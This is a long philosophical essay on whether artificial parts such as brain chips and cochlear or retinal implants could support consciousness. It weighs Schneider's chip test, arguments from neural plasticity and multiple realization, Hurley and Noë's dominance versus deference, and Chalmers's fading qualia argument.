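The idle-part hypothesis is a particular threat to a test proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider. She wants to know whether silicon, or any other material that engineers might use, can support consciousness. Her suggestion is to put it into someone's brain and ask them. The test goes like this:

1. While the person is awake, surgeons replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness, such as part of the visual field, with a chip. In another version they leave the tissue in place and temporarily suppress it, so that the person has to rely on the chip.
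2. The person introspects. Has any part of their experience gone missing?
3. If something is missing, the surgeons stop. If nothing is, they move on to the next part.
4. The chips pass completely if they end up replacing the whole brain and the person never notices a loss.

A single failure would be weak evidence against the material, since the chip might be badly made. Schneider thinks that only years of failed attempts would suggest that the material itself was unsuitable. If the chips work, she concludes that the material can in principle support consciousness. An artificial intelligence made from such chips might still not be conscious, because it might be organised in the wrong way.

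In the thought experiments that philosophers usually discuss, each chip is a functional duplicate, an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as the biological part would. Schneider accepts that a brain made of such chips would be conscious, but she doubts that anyone will ever build them. An advanced civilisation could perhaps make a gold sphere the size of Venus, she says, but it would need a reason to. She wants a test because real chips will probably copy only as much of a neuron as the job requires, and what they leave out may be what matters for consciousness.

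### Why should anyone believe the answer?

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the people who need the chip test shouldn't trust it. If surgeons replaced a woman's entire brain with silicon and she reported that she had checked and was as conscious as ever, Schneider would not accept this as proof, because a machine that processed information like a brain would say the same thing whether or not it was conscious. But the person at the last stage of the chip test is such a machine, and one stage earlier she is almost one. If her report can't be trusted at the end, it is hard to see why it should have been reliable shortly before.

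Schneider can reply that she trusts the early reports, when only one small part is artificial and the person is otherwise a normal human being. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer with a deliberately simplified example. Suppose the brain has a module for introspection, which finds out what a person is experiencing by sending queries to other regions and reading their replies. One of those regions normally hosts the feeling of thirst. Surgeons suppress it and connect a chip that sends the same signals. When the module queries the chip, it gets the usual reply, and the person sincerely reports feeling thirsty, whether or not the chip produces any feeling.

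The brain surely has no module that simple, but the argument requires only two assumptions: that introspection depends on signals from other parts of the brain, and that a good chip reproduces those signals. Schneider can't easily reject the second, because she was worried about chips that perform a brain region's function without its experience.

Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection can't be wrong, because a judgement like "I'm feeling this" contains the feeling it is about. Udell and Schwitzgebel think this doesn't solve the problem, because the fully silicon person might then not be introspecting at all, only doing something that looks like introspection from outside. The same might be true of the person at any earlier stage.

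In an exchange on Schwitzgebel's blog, Schneider had already considered chips that trick people into thinking they are still conscious of something. She called them "sham qualia" chips (*qualia* are the felt qualities of experience). She argued that fooling someone about their whole visual experience would take a great deal of effort, and that we would probably know if medical researchers were trying to do it. Her argument applies to deliberate deception, but not to the thirst chip, whose designers were trying in good faith to copy what a brain region does.

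The objection is strongest against people who have general doubts about silicon. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that someone with a narrower worry could still use the test. For example, a theorist who thinks consciousness depends on a particular pattern of organisation might use gradual replacement to check that the chips preserve it.

### A true report and an idle chip

Compensation causes a separate problem, which would remain even if introspection were perfect. When the thirst chip does its job, the person might report a feeling she doesn't have. If the chip is idle, her report of thirst is true, but other tissue is producing the feeling and we wrongly credit the chip.

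Gradual replacement makes such compensation more likely. Schneider wants small steps so that a loss will show up before it becomes serious, but the brain also copes best with small losses when it has time to recover between them. If surgeons replaced one patch a year, a run of good reports might show only that the brain was adapting as it does to a slow-growing tumour. The same problem arises for Thesea, the patient Sunday Grève and Yu imagine, because she has time to integrate each implant before the next operation.

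Once the chips have replaced the whole brain, no living tissue is left to compensate, so the chips must be doing whatever the person can still do. Her reports would then be strong evidence about the chips if we could believe them, but by that point she is the silicon person whose word Schneider doesn't accept. Her earlier reports are more believable, but they are weak evidence about the chips because living tissue could still be compensating.

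The version with temporary suppression is less open to this objection. If surgeons disable a region for a minute while the chip takes its place, the rest of the brain has no time to grow new connections. The glioma surgeons already do the suppression step when they briefly disable a patch of brain to find out whether the patient needs it. The rat experiment on the hippocampus combined suppression with a device that took over, but it tested memory, not experience.

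Even a one-minute test may give the brain time to compensate. *Neuroplasticity* reports that some compensation near an injury happens quickly, probably because dormant connections become active. The brain may also have shifted the work elsewhere before the test began, particularly if the region was diseased. Surgeons would therefore also need to suppress the region with the chip switched off. If the person loses nothing then, her good report with the chip on is not evidence that the chip contributes anything.

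A quick test also has the opposite weakness, because a good brain chip might fail on its first day if the brain had not yet learned its signals. Cochlear implants, for example, sound strange at first and become useful over months. The obvious remedy is to allow months of learning and then switch the chip off without warning. Switching off an idle chip would make no difference. If some experience vanished at once, the chip had been contributing to it, although it might have been only a cause of the experience and not part of its realizer.

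### Could the person miss a change?

Schneider says that people who lost part of their visual field would probably notice. They probably would if the loss were sudden, but people with glaucoma, an eye disease that slowly destroys the optic nerve, often lose a good deal of their side vision before they realise it. Udell and Schwitzgebel remark that an error can be easier to make when people slip into it gradually.

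Memory and language could both hide a gradual change. A person can compare today's experience only with what she remembers, and each day's experience may become the new standard. She may also describe the changed experience in the same words as before. Four of the five women in Dorman's study came to call their implant's sound "normal", although the sound they matched to it was still far from a normal voice. They could show this difference only because they had a healthy ear for comparison. Someone whose whole auditory cortex had slowly changed would have no similar comparison.

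Adaptation doesn't necessarily hide a loss. Argus II recipients used their implants for years and still said that what they saw was nothing like the sight they remembered, so people can apparently still notice a large difference after a lot of practice. Adaptation is more likely to hide small changes, which gradual replacement is designed to produce.

Switching quickly between the living region and the chip would help, because the person could compare the two within seconds. But it would not answer Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection. If the chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, she will report no difference, whether or not there is one, however often the surgeons switch.

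### Why today's implants mostly escape

Hardly any of this applies to the ordinary cochlear implant. When a profoundly deaf person takes off the processor, the sound stops, whereas the idle-part hypothesis predicts that it would continue. Glennon's trained rats likewise performed at chance when the researchers switched their implants off. Retinal implants pass a similar test. When staff stimulate a single electrode with the camera off, the recipient sees a flash.

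With an implant, a person with no natural hearing can repeat a sentence she has never heard before, so the words must have reached her through the device. If the implant only made the brain more alert to remaining natural hearing, she couldn't do this.

The exceptions are people with some natural sense left. A hybrid implant user still hears low notes without the device, and someone with a retinal implant may still have a little sight, which could improve for reasons unrelated to the implant. The artificial silicon retina was especially hard to check because it ran on the light entering the eye, so nobody could switch it off and keep the surrounding retina working as usual.

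The idle-part hypothesis fails for sensory implants because they bring in information from outside. However well a deaf person's brain adapts, it can't work out what a stranger is saying if no signal arrives. A chip deep in the cortex would be different, because it would process information that the brain already had, and other tissue might learn to process it instead. The hypothesis is therefore less plausible for the implants people have now than for those from which we would learn most about whether an artificial part can realize an experience.

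## Does the brain's ability to learn artificial signals support substrate independence?

If people can learn to follow a conversation through an implant's unfamiliar signals, conscious hearing seems less tied to its usual machinery than one might have expected. This can appear to count in favour of artificial parts, but it doesn't by itself show that conscious hearing needs no living machinery.

Philosophers have made similar arguments from the brain's flexibility for more than fifty years, though with brain injuries in mind rather than implants.

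### From brain injuries to machines

They opposed identity theory, the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, as water is H2O. If pain is a certain kind of brain state, any two creatures in pain must share that state. In his 1967 paper "Psychological Predicates", Hilary Putnam objected that different species probably don't share it. If a mammal and an octopus can have even one psychological state in common while their corresponding physical states differ, identity theory is false.

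Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, credited the argument to Putnam and rested it on three kinds of evidence, the first being plasticity. They cited the psychologist Karl Lashley's doctrine of equipotentiality, that many different brain structures can each serve many different psychological functions. They admitted that the doctrine might not hold in general, but thought it clear that the same type of psychological process is often associated with different neural structures. For example, an injury early in life can lead right-handed people to develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left.

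Their second kind of evidence was evolution, which may have produced pain in distantly related species through different physiology. Third, they argued that if psychological terms can apply to artefacts at all, someone could probably build a machine that resembles an organism psychologically but not physically.

Block and Fodor introduced the point about machines with a separate assumption, that it makes sense to apply psychological terms to artefacts. They didn't infer it from the point about injuries. Like Endicott's cases, the injuries show only that one piece of neural tissue can replace another.

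In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro suggest that people find multiple realization obvious largely because they think of the mind as a computer. The same word processor can run on many machines, so if thinking is literally computing, it seems that other hardware could think too. Polger and Shapiro question whether thinking is literally computing, since digestion also turns an input into an output and nobody regards the stomach as a computer. If they are right about why the idea appeals to people, plasticity was never the main reason for believing that minds could run on silicon.

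### When do two realizers really differ?

A watch with a slightly longer minute hand isn't a new way of realizing a watch. Polger and Shapiro complain that philosophers had never said how different two realizers must be, or how similar the things they realize. They propose a test in *On Multiple Realization*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association). Two things, A and B, are multiple realizers of some kind if:

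1. one way of classifying things puts A and B in the same kind;
2. another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first;
4. the difference between them is of another sort from the ordinary variation within the kind.

Digital and analogue watches meet all the conditions. Both are watches, a jeweller would repair them in different ways, and the mechanisms that make them different also enable each to keep time. Two analogue watches with different minute hands fail the fourth condition, and an hourglass fails the first because it isn't enough like a watch.

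A cochlear implant and a set of hair cells also seem to pass the test for multiple realization. Both turn sound into activity in the auditory nerve, but they use different mechanisms, and the difference is unlike the ordinary variation between two people's ears. So the job of turning sound into nerve signals is multiply realized, and one of its realizers is artificial. This supports functionalism about what ears do, but it is not evidence about what realizes the experience of hearing.

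To support substrate independence for experience, a case would have to involve the same kind of experience with relevantly different realizers. An implant user's first year doesn't usually provide such a case. Polger and Shapiro point out elsewhere that when learning changes synapses, it usually changes the mental state too, so the case is "different-and-different" rather than "same-but-different". If a woman's brain changes over the year and voices no longer sound like chimes to her, her experience has changed along with her brain.

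A better comparison might be between a parent's voice as she heard it before going deaf and the same voice heard through the implant after years of practice. Whether these count as the same experience depends on how finely we describe them. "Hearing her parent speak" covers both, while "hearing a voice at its natural pitch" may cover only the first. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) objected that philosophers get multiple realization too easily by describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They argued that it stops being plausible when both are described at the same level of detail. For example, the women in Dorman's study still heard voices as too high after years of use. They have recovered the experience of hearing a voice if we describe it coarsely, but a finer description shows that both the experience and the signal are different.

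The hybrid users whose electrodes shifted in pitch towards their natural hearing come closer to providing the evidence the functionalist needs. If the two pitches ended up identical, natural and electrical signals would be producing the same experience. But an identity theorist would attribute this to the two signals having come to produce the same kind of activity somewhere in the brain, and we can't tell from pitch matching whether they had.

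### Are dormant connections a different realizer?

Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, go further and argue that plasticity favours identity theory. They say that a brain recovers a function through mechanisms it already had before the injury.

Maimon and Hemmo's first example is the loss of language after a stroke in the left hemisphere. In the first few months, areas on the right become active when the patient tries to use language. This apparent takeover by the right hemisphere uses a network that already spanned both hemispheres. The left side normally inhibits the right, and the stroke lifts the inhibition. Recovery through the right side is also limited. Patients do best if the left side resumes its work, usually after about six months, and some researchers think that prolonged activity on the right hinders recovery.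 Maimon and Hemmo conclude that patients regain the original mental state only when the original kind of neural process returns, and otherwise have a different one.

They make a similar point about sighted people who wear a blindfold for several days. Their visual cortex starts to respond during touch tasks such as reading Braille, and stops almost as soon as the blindfold comes off. New connections can't grow and disappear that quickly, so touch must have been using connections that already existed.

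This is good evidence about how the change happens, but it isn't enough to show that the realizer is the same. The right hemisphere might process language differently from the left, even if it uses connections it has always had. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare how the two hemispheres process language.

Maimon and Hemmo's example also supports their argument better than Block and Fodor's example would, which concerned injury in early life. A child's recovery of language after losing a whole hemisphere looks more like the same function with a different realizer. An identity theorist could reply that the surviving hemispheres Kliemann's group scanned contained the usual seven networks, so the realizer may be of a familiar kind in an unusual place.

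The disagreement partly reflects different standards for multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro ask whether two mechanisms differ in a relevant way, while Maimon and Hemmo require the realizers to share no relevant physical property. Two pieces of human cortex are unlikely to meet Maimon and Hemmo's condition, so any change within a living brain would be hard to count as multiple realization by their standard.

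### Does the area or the source decide what an experience is like?

A more direct approach is to ask what a person feels when signals from one sense reach a brain area that normally serves another. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, distinguish two possible results. In cortical dominance, the area determines what the experience is like, so the person feels what activity there has always produced. In cortical deference, the source of the input determines this, so activity in the same area comes to produce a new kind of experience.

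Hurley and Noë's main example of dominance is phantom touch. When someone strokes the face of a person who has lost an arm, the person may feel the touch on the missing arm as well as on the face. Hurley and Noë think signals from the face have invaded the neighbouring area of cortex, which used to receive signals from the arm, and that activity there still feels like a touch on the arm. The more recent scans by Schone's group make an invasion less likely, because the lips' map didn't spread into the hand's after amputation. The sensation could still be a case of dominance if the face had always had weak connections to the arm's area.

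In a more dramatic example of deference, researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the retina grew into the auditory pathway. As the animals matured, the auditory cortex developed an orderly map of the visual field. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes how it also contained groups of cells that responded to lines at a particular angle. These groups are characteristic of the primary visual cortex (V1).

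To find out how the animals perceived light, the researchers used ferrets in which they had rewired only one hemisphere. They trained the ferrets to respond differently to light and sound, presenting both to the normal hemisphere. Then they showed a light in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have given the response for sound, but they gave the response for light. The laboratory of Sarah Pallas, who began the experiment, explains on its Georgia State University page that this contradicted the "labeled lines" view, on which activity in the auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound.

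According to Hurley and Noë, the philosopher Ned Block doubted that the ferrets showed a change in the quality of experience. The auditory cortex had come to represent visual information and guide visual behaviour, but the animals' responses don't show what the experience was like for them. A ferret might have sorted the stimuli by location or movement. The objection seems fair, though it applies to almost any conclusion about an animal's experience.

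Hurley and Noë give more weight to Braille readers because people can describe what they feel. In people blind from birth or early childhood, the visual cortex is active while they read Braille. When researchers briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses through the scalp, the readers made mistakes, and some reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. In sighted people, the same pulses disturbed vision but not touch. This suggests that activity in the blind readers' visual cortex contributes to feeling by touch rather than to seeing.

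But the visual cortex might help a blind person recognise letters without being part of what realizes the feeling of the dots. Maimon and Hemmo mention a finding that fits this suggestion: when blind people swept a finger over Braille dots without having to tell patterns apart, their visual cortex didn't become active. Presumably they still felt the dots. The reports of missing and extra dots are evidence against the suggestion, because they suggest that what the readers felt changed, and not only their ability to interpret it.

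### A dilemma about Braille

Maimon and Hemmo think that the Braille case defeats multiple realization however we describe it. If the blind reader's experience is a kind of vision, then blind and sighted readers have the same kind of experience and activity in the same area underlies both, as identity theory predicts. If the blind reader's experience isn't vision, then the same activity goes with two different kinds of experience, whereas multiple realization requires one kind of experience with different physical bases. The second description would also mean that two people could differ mentally without differing physically, which most physicalists would reject.

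The second half of the dilemma assumes that activity in the same area is the same kind of activity. Hurley and Noë deny this in an outline of their argument. They accept that experience can't differ unless the brain does, but rerouting can change how even single cells behave. The ferrets' auditory cortex clearly worked differently than it does in other ferrets. If a blind reader's visual cortex also works differently from a sighted person's, it isn't surprising that its activity goes with a different experience.

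Maimon and Hemmo also overlook a third description, in which the shared experience is touch. Sighted and blind people who read Braille by touch both feel dots, but the visual cortex may help realize that feeling only in the blind readers. This has the right form for multiple realization, but it may still fail Polger and Shapiro's test if the visual cortex does the same work in the same way as the areas that normally serve touch. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, whom Maimon and Hemmo cite, illustrates this point with kidneys. Having two of them does not make filtering blood multiply realized.

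The same difficulty arises with the ferrets, whose auditory cortex came to process visual input by coming to resemble V1. This suggests that an area's location matters less than one might have thought, but its organisation matters a great deal.

### Learning to see with the skin

Hurley and Noë drew on sensory substitution to explain why some cases show dominance and others deference. In the best-known version, developed by Paul Bach-y-Rita, a camera on a blind person's head or shoulder controls a grid of vibrators on the back or thigh.

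At first users feel only vibrations. With practice, sometimes after a few minutes, they report objects arranged in the space in front of them, some partly hiding others. This happens only if they move the camera themselves. If the camera stays still or someone else moves it, they continue to feel a pattern on the skin.

To explain this, Hurley and Noë propose that each sense has its own rules for how stimulation changes as a person moves. In vision, an object takes up more of the visual field as a person walks towards it, and shifts to the right as they turn left. The camera makes the vibrations follow these rules too. Hurley and Noë argue that as users master the rules, their experience becomes more like seeing, even though the signals still arrive through the skin.

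On this view, deference occurs when the new input forms part of such a pattern and the person can explore it. Dominance occurs when the input is "dangling", unconnected to anything the person does, as when an experimenter strokes an amputee's face. Hurley and Noë predict that if the amputee stroked his own face while watching in a mirror, the phantom touch would give way to an ordinary touch on the face.

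The theory makes predictions like this, which is a virtue, but some of the evidence is hard for it to explain. The artificial-hand users who went on feeling touches in the wrong place had moved the hand themselves and seen it touch things, so the input does not seem to have been dangling. Hurley and Noë also admit that they have no worked-out account of synaesthesia, in which a spoken word may activate a colour area of the cortex and make the listener see a colour.

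It isn't clear that the experience of using a sensory substitution device becomes visual. Block and Jesse Prinz hold that it remains touch or hearing, and Farina, in *Neither Touch nor Vision*, describes the debate as something of a stalemate. Fiona Macpherson holds that trained users' perception belongs to neither sense, according to *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. When Malika Auvray and colleagues trained sighted people with a device that turns camera images into sound, one participant called the experience visual when he was locating an object and auditory when he was recognising its shape.

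*Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution* (Briscoe, 2015) suggests instead that the perceptual system infers what is causing the stimulation. A person who hears a knock attributes it to someone at the door, but still experiences it as a sound. If users come to sense distant objects in a similar way, they could do so without the vibrations coming to feel like sight.

Brain scans also cast doubt on Hurley and Noë's assumption that signals from the device went to the cortical area for touch throughout. Kiverstein and Farina describe a study in which blind people learned to recognise the orientation of a letter from electrical pulses on the tongue, and their visual cortex became active. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports similar findings from other devices. Kiverstein and Farina count this as deference, since touch signals in the visual cortex produce a new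 type of experience. But if the experience is partly visual and the visual cortex is active, dominance would explain the experience just as well.

### Where the experience happens

Hurley and Noë have both argued elsewhere that the machinery of consciousness includes the body and its surroundings. If their explanation of why experiences change is right, this is a natural conclusion to draw from it. But the philosopher Andy Clark raised two objections to this inference in 2009, and Kiverstein and Farina accept both.

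First, the theory explains what an experience is of, which is different from what it consists of. A photograph is of the Eiffel Tower because light travelled from the tower to the camera, but the tower isn't part of the photograph. Similarly, a person's movements might explain why activity in her cortex gives her an experience of an object two metres away, even though the experience takes place entirely in her head.

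Clark's second objection is to the claim that we can understand the quality of an experience only through the wider loop of brain, body and world. Hurley and Noë point out that naming an active brain area doesn't tell us why its activity feels like seeing. But neuroscientists can also describe what that area does together with others, such as making information available for planning an action or reporting what is there. Such an explanation can refer to the same skills while locating the machinery inside the skull.

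Kiverstein and Farina nevertheless believe that a substitution device can become part of the realizer once the brain treats it as part of the body. They compare it to a rake that monkeys learn to use to reach food. As the monkeys learn, some of their neurons begin to respond to things near the rake's tip as they did to things near the hand. David Chalmers objected that the device does the job of an eye, and nobody counts the eyes as part of the neural correlate of consciousness. They reply that the eyes may contribute more than he supposes, because details such as the resolution of the device's camera affect what the experience is like.

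This reply doesn't seem strong enough, because a device can affect an experience in detail and still only cause it, as a telephone line does. Chalmers's objection also applies directly to cochlear and retinal implants, even when the brain has fully adjusted to them.

### What implants add

An ordinary cochlear implant stimulates the usual pathway, so we can't use it to test whether the auditory cortex or the source of its input makes an experience one of hearing. Dominance and deference both predict that the person will hear, the first because her auditory cortex is active and the second because the source is sound.

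Pitch is different because the implant often sends low notes to nerve cells that used to signal higher ones. If the cells' old role determines what the person hears, those notes should keep sounding too high. If what the person hears depends instead on the cells' new input, the pitch should fall until it matches the actual sound. It fell in many hybrid users but hardly changed in Dorman's participants, so neither principle holds for everyone, even within hearing.

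Hurley and Noë discuss a similar case in vision. In 1962, James Taylor described a man who wore goggles that swapped left and right. After long, active practice, the man reported that things on the left looked as if they were on the left again. Charles Harris argued that the man's vision had stayed reversed and only come to seem normal, as mirror writing does to someone who practises it. Harris thought the change was in where the man felt his limbs to be. Hurley and Noë are sceptical, because they expect that if all the man's skills were the same either way, his experience would be the same too.

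The women Dorman studied give Harris's idea some support, because most of them came to call their implant's sound "normal" even though voices still sounded higher through it than through their healthy ear. But the comparison with the goggles isn't exact. The implants hadn't restored all the skills of normal hearing, so Hurley and Noë could expect some difference to remain.

Cortical visual implants give the clearest hint of dominance between senses. People who have been blind for decades can still see flashes of light, called phosphenes, when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex, even though the area may have been responding to touch and sound for years. If the camera is off, no light helps cause the phosphene, so its visual quality seems to come from the cortical area.

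Hurley and Noë could reply that a pulse delivered by a technician is a clear example of dangling input, for which their theory predicts dominance anyway. Connecting the camera wouldn't settle the matter, because the source would be light and the area visual, so both dominance and deference would predict seeing. Connecting a microphone might be more informative. If the recipient used it for months and could change the signal by moving her head, dominance would predict that she would keep seeing flashes, now in time with the sounds around her, while deference would predict that she would begin to hear.

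Early experience of sight may also determine the result. Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex disturbed touch in people who had been blind since early childhood, but not in people who had lost their sight at about 14 or 15. Braille reading hadn't activated the visual cortex in the second group, so this isn't a direct test of dominance. Still, an area that has produced visual experience for years may keep producing it where an area without that history would not.

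Dominance wouldn't refute functionalism. An area that stops receiving signals from the eyes may keep many of its connections to the rest of the brain, and therefore much of its role. A functionalist could say that this role, rather than the particular cells, explains why stimulating the area still makes a person see light.

### Four different claims

People who say that the brain's learning shows the flexibility of consciousness may have any of four claims in mind, each stronger than the last:

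1. Experience doesn't depend on the exact code in which signals reach the brain.
2. It doesn't depend on the natural sense organ.
3. It doesn't depend on one particular patch of cortex.
4. It doesn't depend on living tissue.

Adaptation to implants strongly supports the first claim if "experience" means some experience of sound or light. The evidence is much weaker if it means exactly the same experience, since learning doesn't always make a voice sound natural again.

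Implants are also good evidence for the second claim, but learning adds little to it, because users can hear something from the day the implant is switched on. Their progress over the following months shows that they can do without the natural organ for everyday purposes such as conversation.

Implants provide little evidence for the third claim, because they send signals into the usual brain areas or stimulate those areas directly. The findings from ferrets, Braille readers and people with one hemisphere all suggest that some functions can move to other parts of the brain. But the ferrets were rewired just after birth, the Braille readers' visual cortex may only help with recognition, and phosphenes after long blindness suggest that an adult's visual cortex keeps its connection with sight. The claim is probably true of some experiences in some brains, particularly young ones. It doesn't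 follow that any patch of cortex could support these experiences, and the ferret findings suggest that the new patch may have to become like the old one.

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the first three, because showing that particular things are dispensable doesn't show that a whole class of things is. A choir can perform without any one of its singers, but it can't perform with no singers. In every case of adaptation, something about the signal, the sense organ or the location changed while a large amount of living brain tissue remained in place, so none of these cases tested whether living brain tissue is dispensable.

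The first three claims do not seem to make the fourth more likely, because evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more probable on the first theory than on the second. Suppose a functionalist gives a 90% chance that people will adapt to implants. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living neurons has no reason to give a lower figure, since living neurons can adapt to new signals. If both give 90%, a person who began with even odds between the two views should still have even odds after learning that people adapt.

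The evidence counts against the view that consciousness needs the original sense organ, or needs each area of cortex to keep its original function. Few people who doubt that silicon could be conscious hold that view. Seth's view, for example, ties consciousness to living organisms, and an organism that learns to use an implant is still alive.

Functionalism would bridge the gap. If it is true, it is no surprise that experience survives a new code or a move to another patch of cortex, and an artificial part with the right pattern of causes and effects could support experience too. (Seth and Rosa Cao have raised doubts about whether silicon could have the right pattern.) But adaptation doesn't show whether functionalism is true, because it fits equally well with the rival idea that the pattern produces experience only when living cells carry it.

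## Would an artificial part have to learn as neurons do?

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that the right pattern of causes and effects is enough for experience, whatever material carries it. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the rest of the brain has no unfamiliar signals to learn, and the argument doesn't rely on adaptation.

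### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The first chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny sensors convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and the response goes out as the usual electrical and chemical signals. As chips replace neighbouring neurons, they can communicate digitally with each other. Eventually no neurons are left, but the person still behaves as before.

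If the silicon brain at the end has no experience, then experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would eliminate rich experience entirely, and Chalmers thinks the laws of nature don't contain jumps like that. Or it might have faded. Halfway through the process, a man Chalmers calls Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while seeing a tepid pink. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience wouldn't fade.

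In a second version, surgeons leave the person's neurons in place and add a silicon backup for a small part of the brain, with a switch between the two. If silicon changed the experience of colour, flipping the switch might change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue. But the person wouldn't notice, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that someone could miss such a change while paying full attention.

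He concludes that any two systems whose functional organisation is the same at a fine enough level of detail have the same experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance, and says the thought experiments make it plausible but do not prove it.

### Why implants are not a small version of this

Chalmers mentions real prostheses only briefly, to show that an artificial neuron isn't an absurd idea. He points out that artificial limbs already exist and that artificial eyes are foreseeable. Treating a cochlear implant as an early step in the series that ends with a silicon brain goes further than he does.

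In the thought experiment, though, the neurons next to a chip receive exactly the signals they would have received anyway, so they keep learning from daily life but don't have to adapt to the chip. A cochlear implant user needs months of learning because the device doesn't duplicate what it replaces. If it did, the woman whose parent sounded like a glockenspiel would presumably have heard something much closer to the voice she remembered.

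Many recipients have been deaf for decades and their brains have changed in that time, so they might need to adapt even to a perfect artificial ear. Chalmers's patient wouldn't have this problem, because each chip takes over from a working neuron. But whatever the reason for the adaptation, it means that something besides the material has changed, and the thought experiment works only if the material is all that changes.

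Joe is puzzling because his experience changes while everything he is disposed to think and say stays the same. An implant user's brain has adapted, and both her experience and what she says about it may have changed. Someone who thinks consciousness needs neurons can accept this without supposing that she is making a strange mistake about her experience. So however good her hearing becomes, an implant that succeeds through adaptation isn't a small-scale instance of Chalmers's case.

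### What would a duplicate have to copy?

Neurons change with use, so it is not obvious what it means for a chip to do "exactly what its neuron did". In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith notes that a neuron responds differently each time it is exposed to the same stimulus. He regards this sensitivity to history as raw material for learning.

We can describe a neuron with two rules. The response rule gives its output at a particular moment:

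output = *f*(input, current settings)

The settings include such things as the strength of its synapses. The learning rule says how they change:

new settings = *g*(current settings, activity, chemical signals)

A fixed chip copies a neuron's response rule and its settings on the day of the operation, while a full duplicate also copies the neuron's learning rule.

An imaginary synapse multiplies its input by a weight to produce its output. The input is always 10 and the weight starts at 1, so the output starts at 10. The weight grows by 0.1 each day the brain uses the synapse while a certain chemical is present. The brain uses the synapse every day for ten days, but the chemical is present on only five of them.

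| | Output at the start | Output after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Living synapse | 10 | 15 |
| Fixed copy | 10 | 10 |
| Copy that learns from use but can't detect the chemical | 10 | 20 |
| Full duplicate | 10 | 15 |

At the start, all four give the same output. Ten days later, the fixed copy is too weak. If the next cell fires only when it receives at least 12, the living synapse now makes it fire and the fixed copy doesn't. The copy that can't detect the chemical is too strong, because it grew stronger on days when it should have stayed the same. So a chip has to learn by the same rule as the synapse, and from the same information.

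The fixed copy fails because it stays the same. Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that a brain changes over time whether or not anyone replaces its parts. A brain with chips should therefore be compared with what it would have become without them.

Chalmers's own definition seems to require a full duplicate. He defines a system's functional organisation to include how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the components. If a synapse's weight is one of those states, the learning rule is part of the organisation, and the fixed copy isn't a duplicate even on the first day. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao similarly suggests counting a unit's internal changes as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond in future.

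In the main version of Chalmers's thought experiment, the backup circuit receives the same inputs as the neurons even when it isn't in control, so its state can change along with theirs. He says the backup could also be completely disconnected and the moral would be the same. But the neurons would keep learning while the backup was disconnected, so after a few days someone would have to copy their latest settings into it before flipping the switch.

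The chip would not have to do the learning itself. An engineer could calculate each night what the living synapse's weight would have become, then reset a fixed chip to match. The chip's output would be right every day, because the chip and engineer together would follow both rules. Clinicians do something distantly similar when they adjust an implant's settings, although they aim to improve hearing, not to copy what the lost cells would have done.

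Nightly updates would still miss faster changes. Cao says we may be able to ignore plasticity if we only want to duplicate what a brain does over a few hundred milliseconds, but that even over short periods, self-modification may matter for adaptation and stability. Fast adaptation can also affect what people experience. If you stare at a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards, partly because cells that respond to downward motion have become less responsive. A visual cortex made of chips that didn't adapt would probably not produce this illusion.

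A part that can't learn might still contribute to experience. People with severe amnesia are conscious, although they form almost no new lasting memories. They are an imperfect test, however, because many of their synapses can still change. A fixed chip might support experience at a given moment, even if it would be a poor replacement for neurons over a month.

### Could anyone build a full duplicate?

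Godfrey-Smith doubts that ordinary computer hardware could do what neurons do. His doubt is about what the hardware does, not what it is made of. Engineers design computers so that running them changes them as little as possible, except where a program calls for it, whereas living cells change continually just from being active.

He also argues that the idea of a perfect duplicate doesn't entirely make sense. Suppose a chip responds a millisecond late. Whether it still does "the same thing" depends on how finely we describe what it does, so functional similarity comes in degrees. As chips replace neurons, small differences in how the brain works should accumulate and eventually change how the person behaves. Since Joe's brain function and behavior would change, it would be less strange if his experience changed too.

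Nitric oxide is a good example of what a chip would have to copy. This small molecule passes freely through cell membranes, so it doesn't travel only along the connections between neurons. According to Godfrey-Smith, such molecules affect plasticity at synapses, and blood vessels and supporting cells also release and absorb them. Nitric oxide could therefore serve as the chemical in the invented example. Drawing on Cao's discussion, Seth says in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of locations.

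Seth adds an example from metabolism. Research from 2023 suggests that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful by-products called reactive oxygen species. A silicon chip does not need this protection, but it must still fire whenever the neuron it replaced would have, so that neighbouring neurons receive the usual signals.

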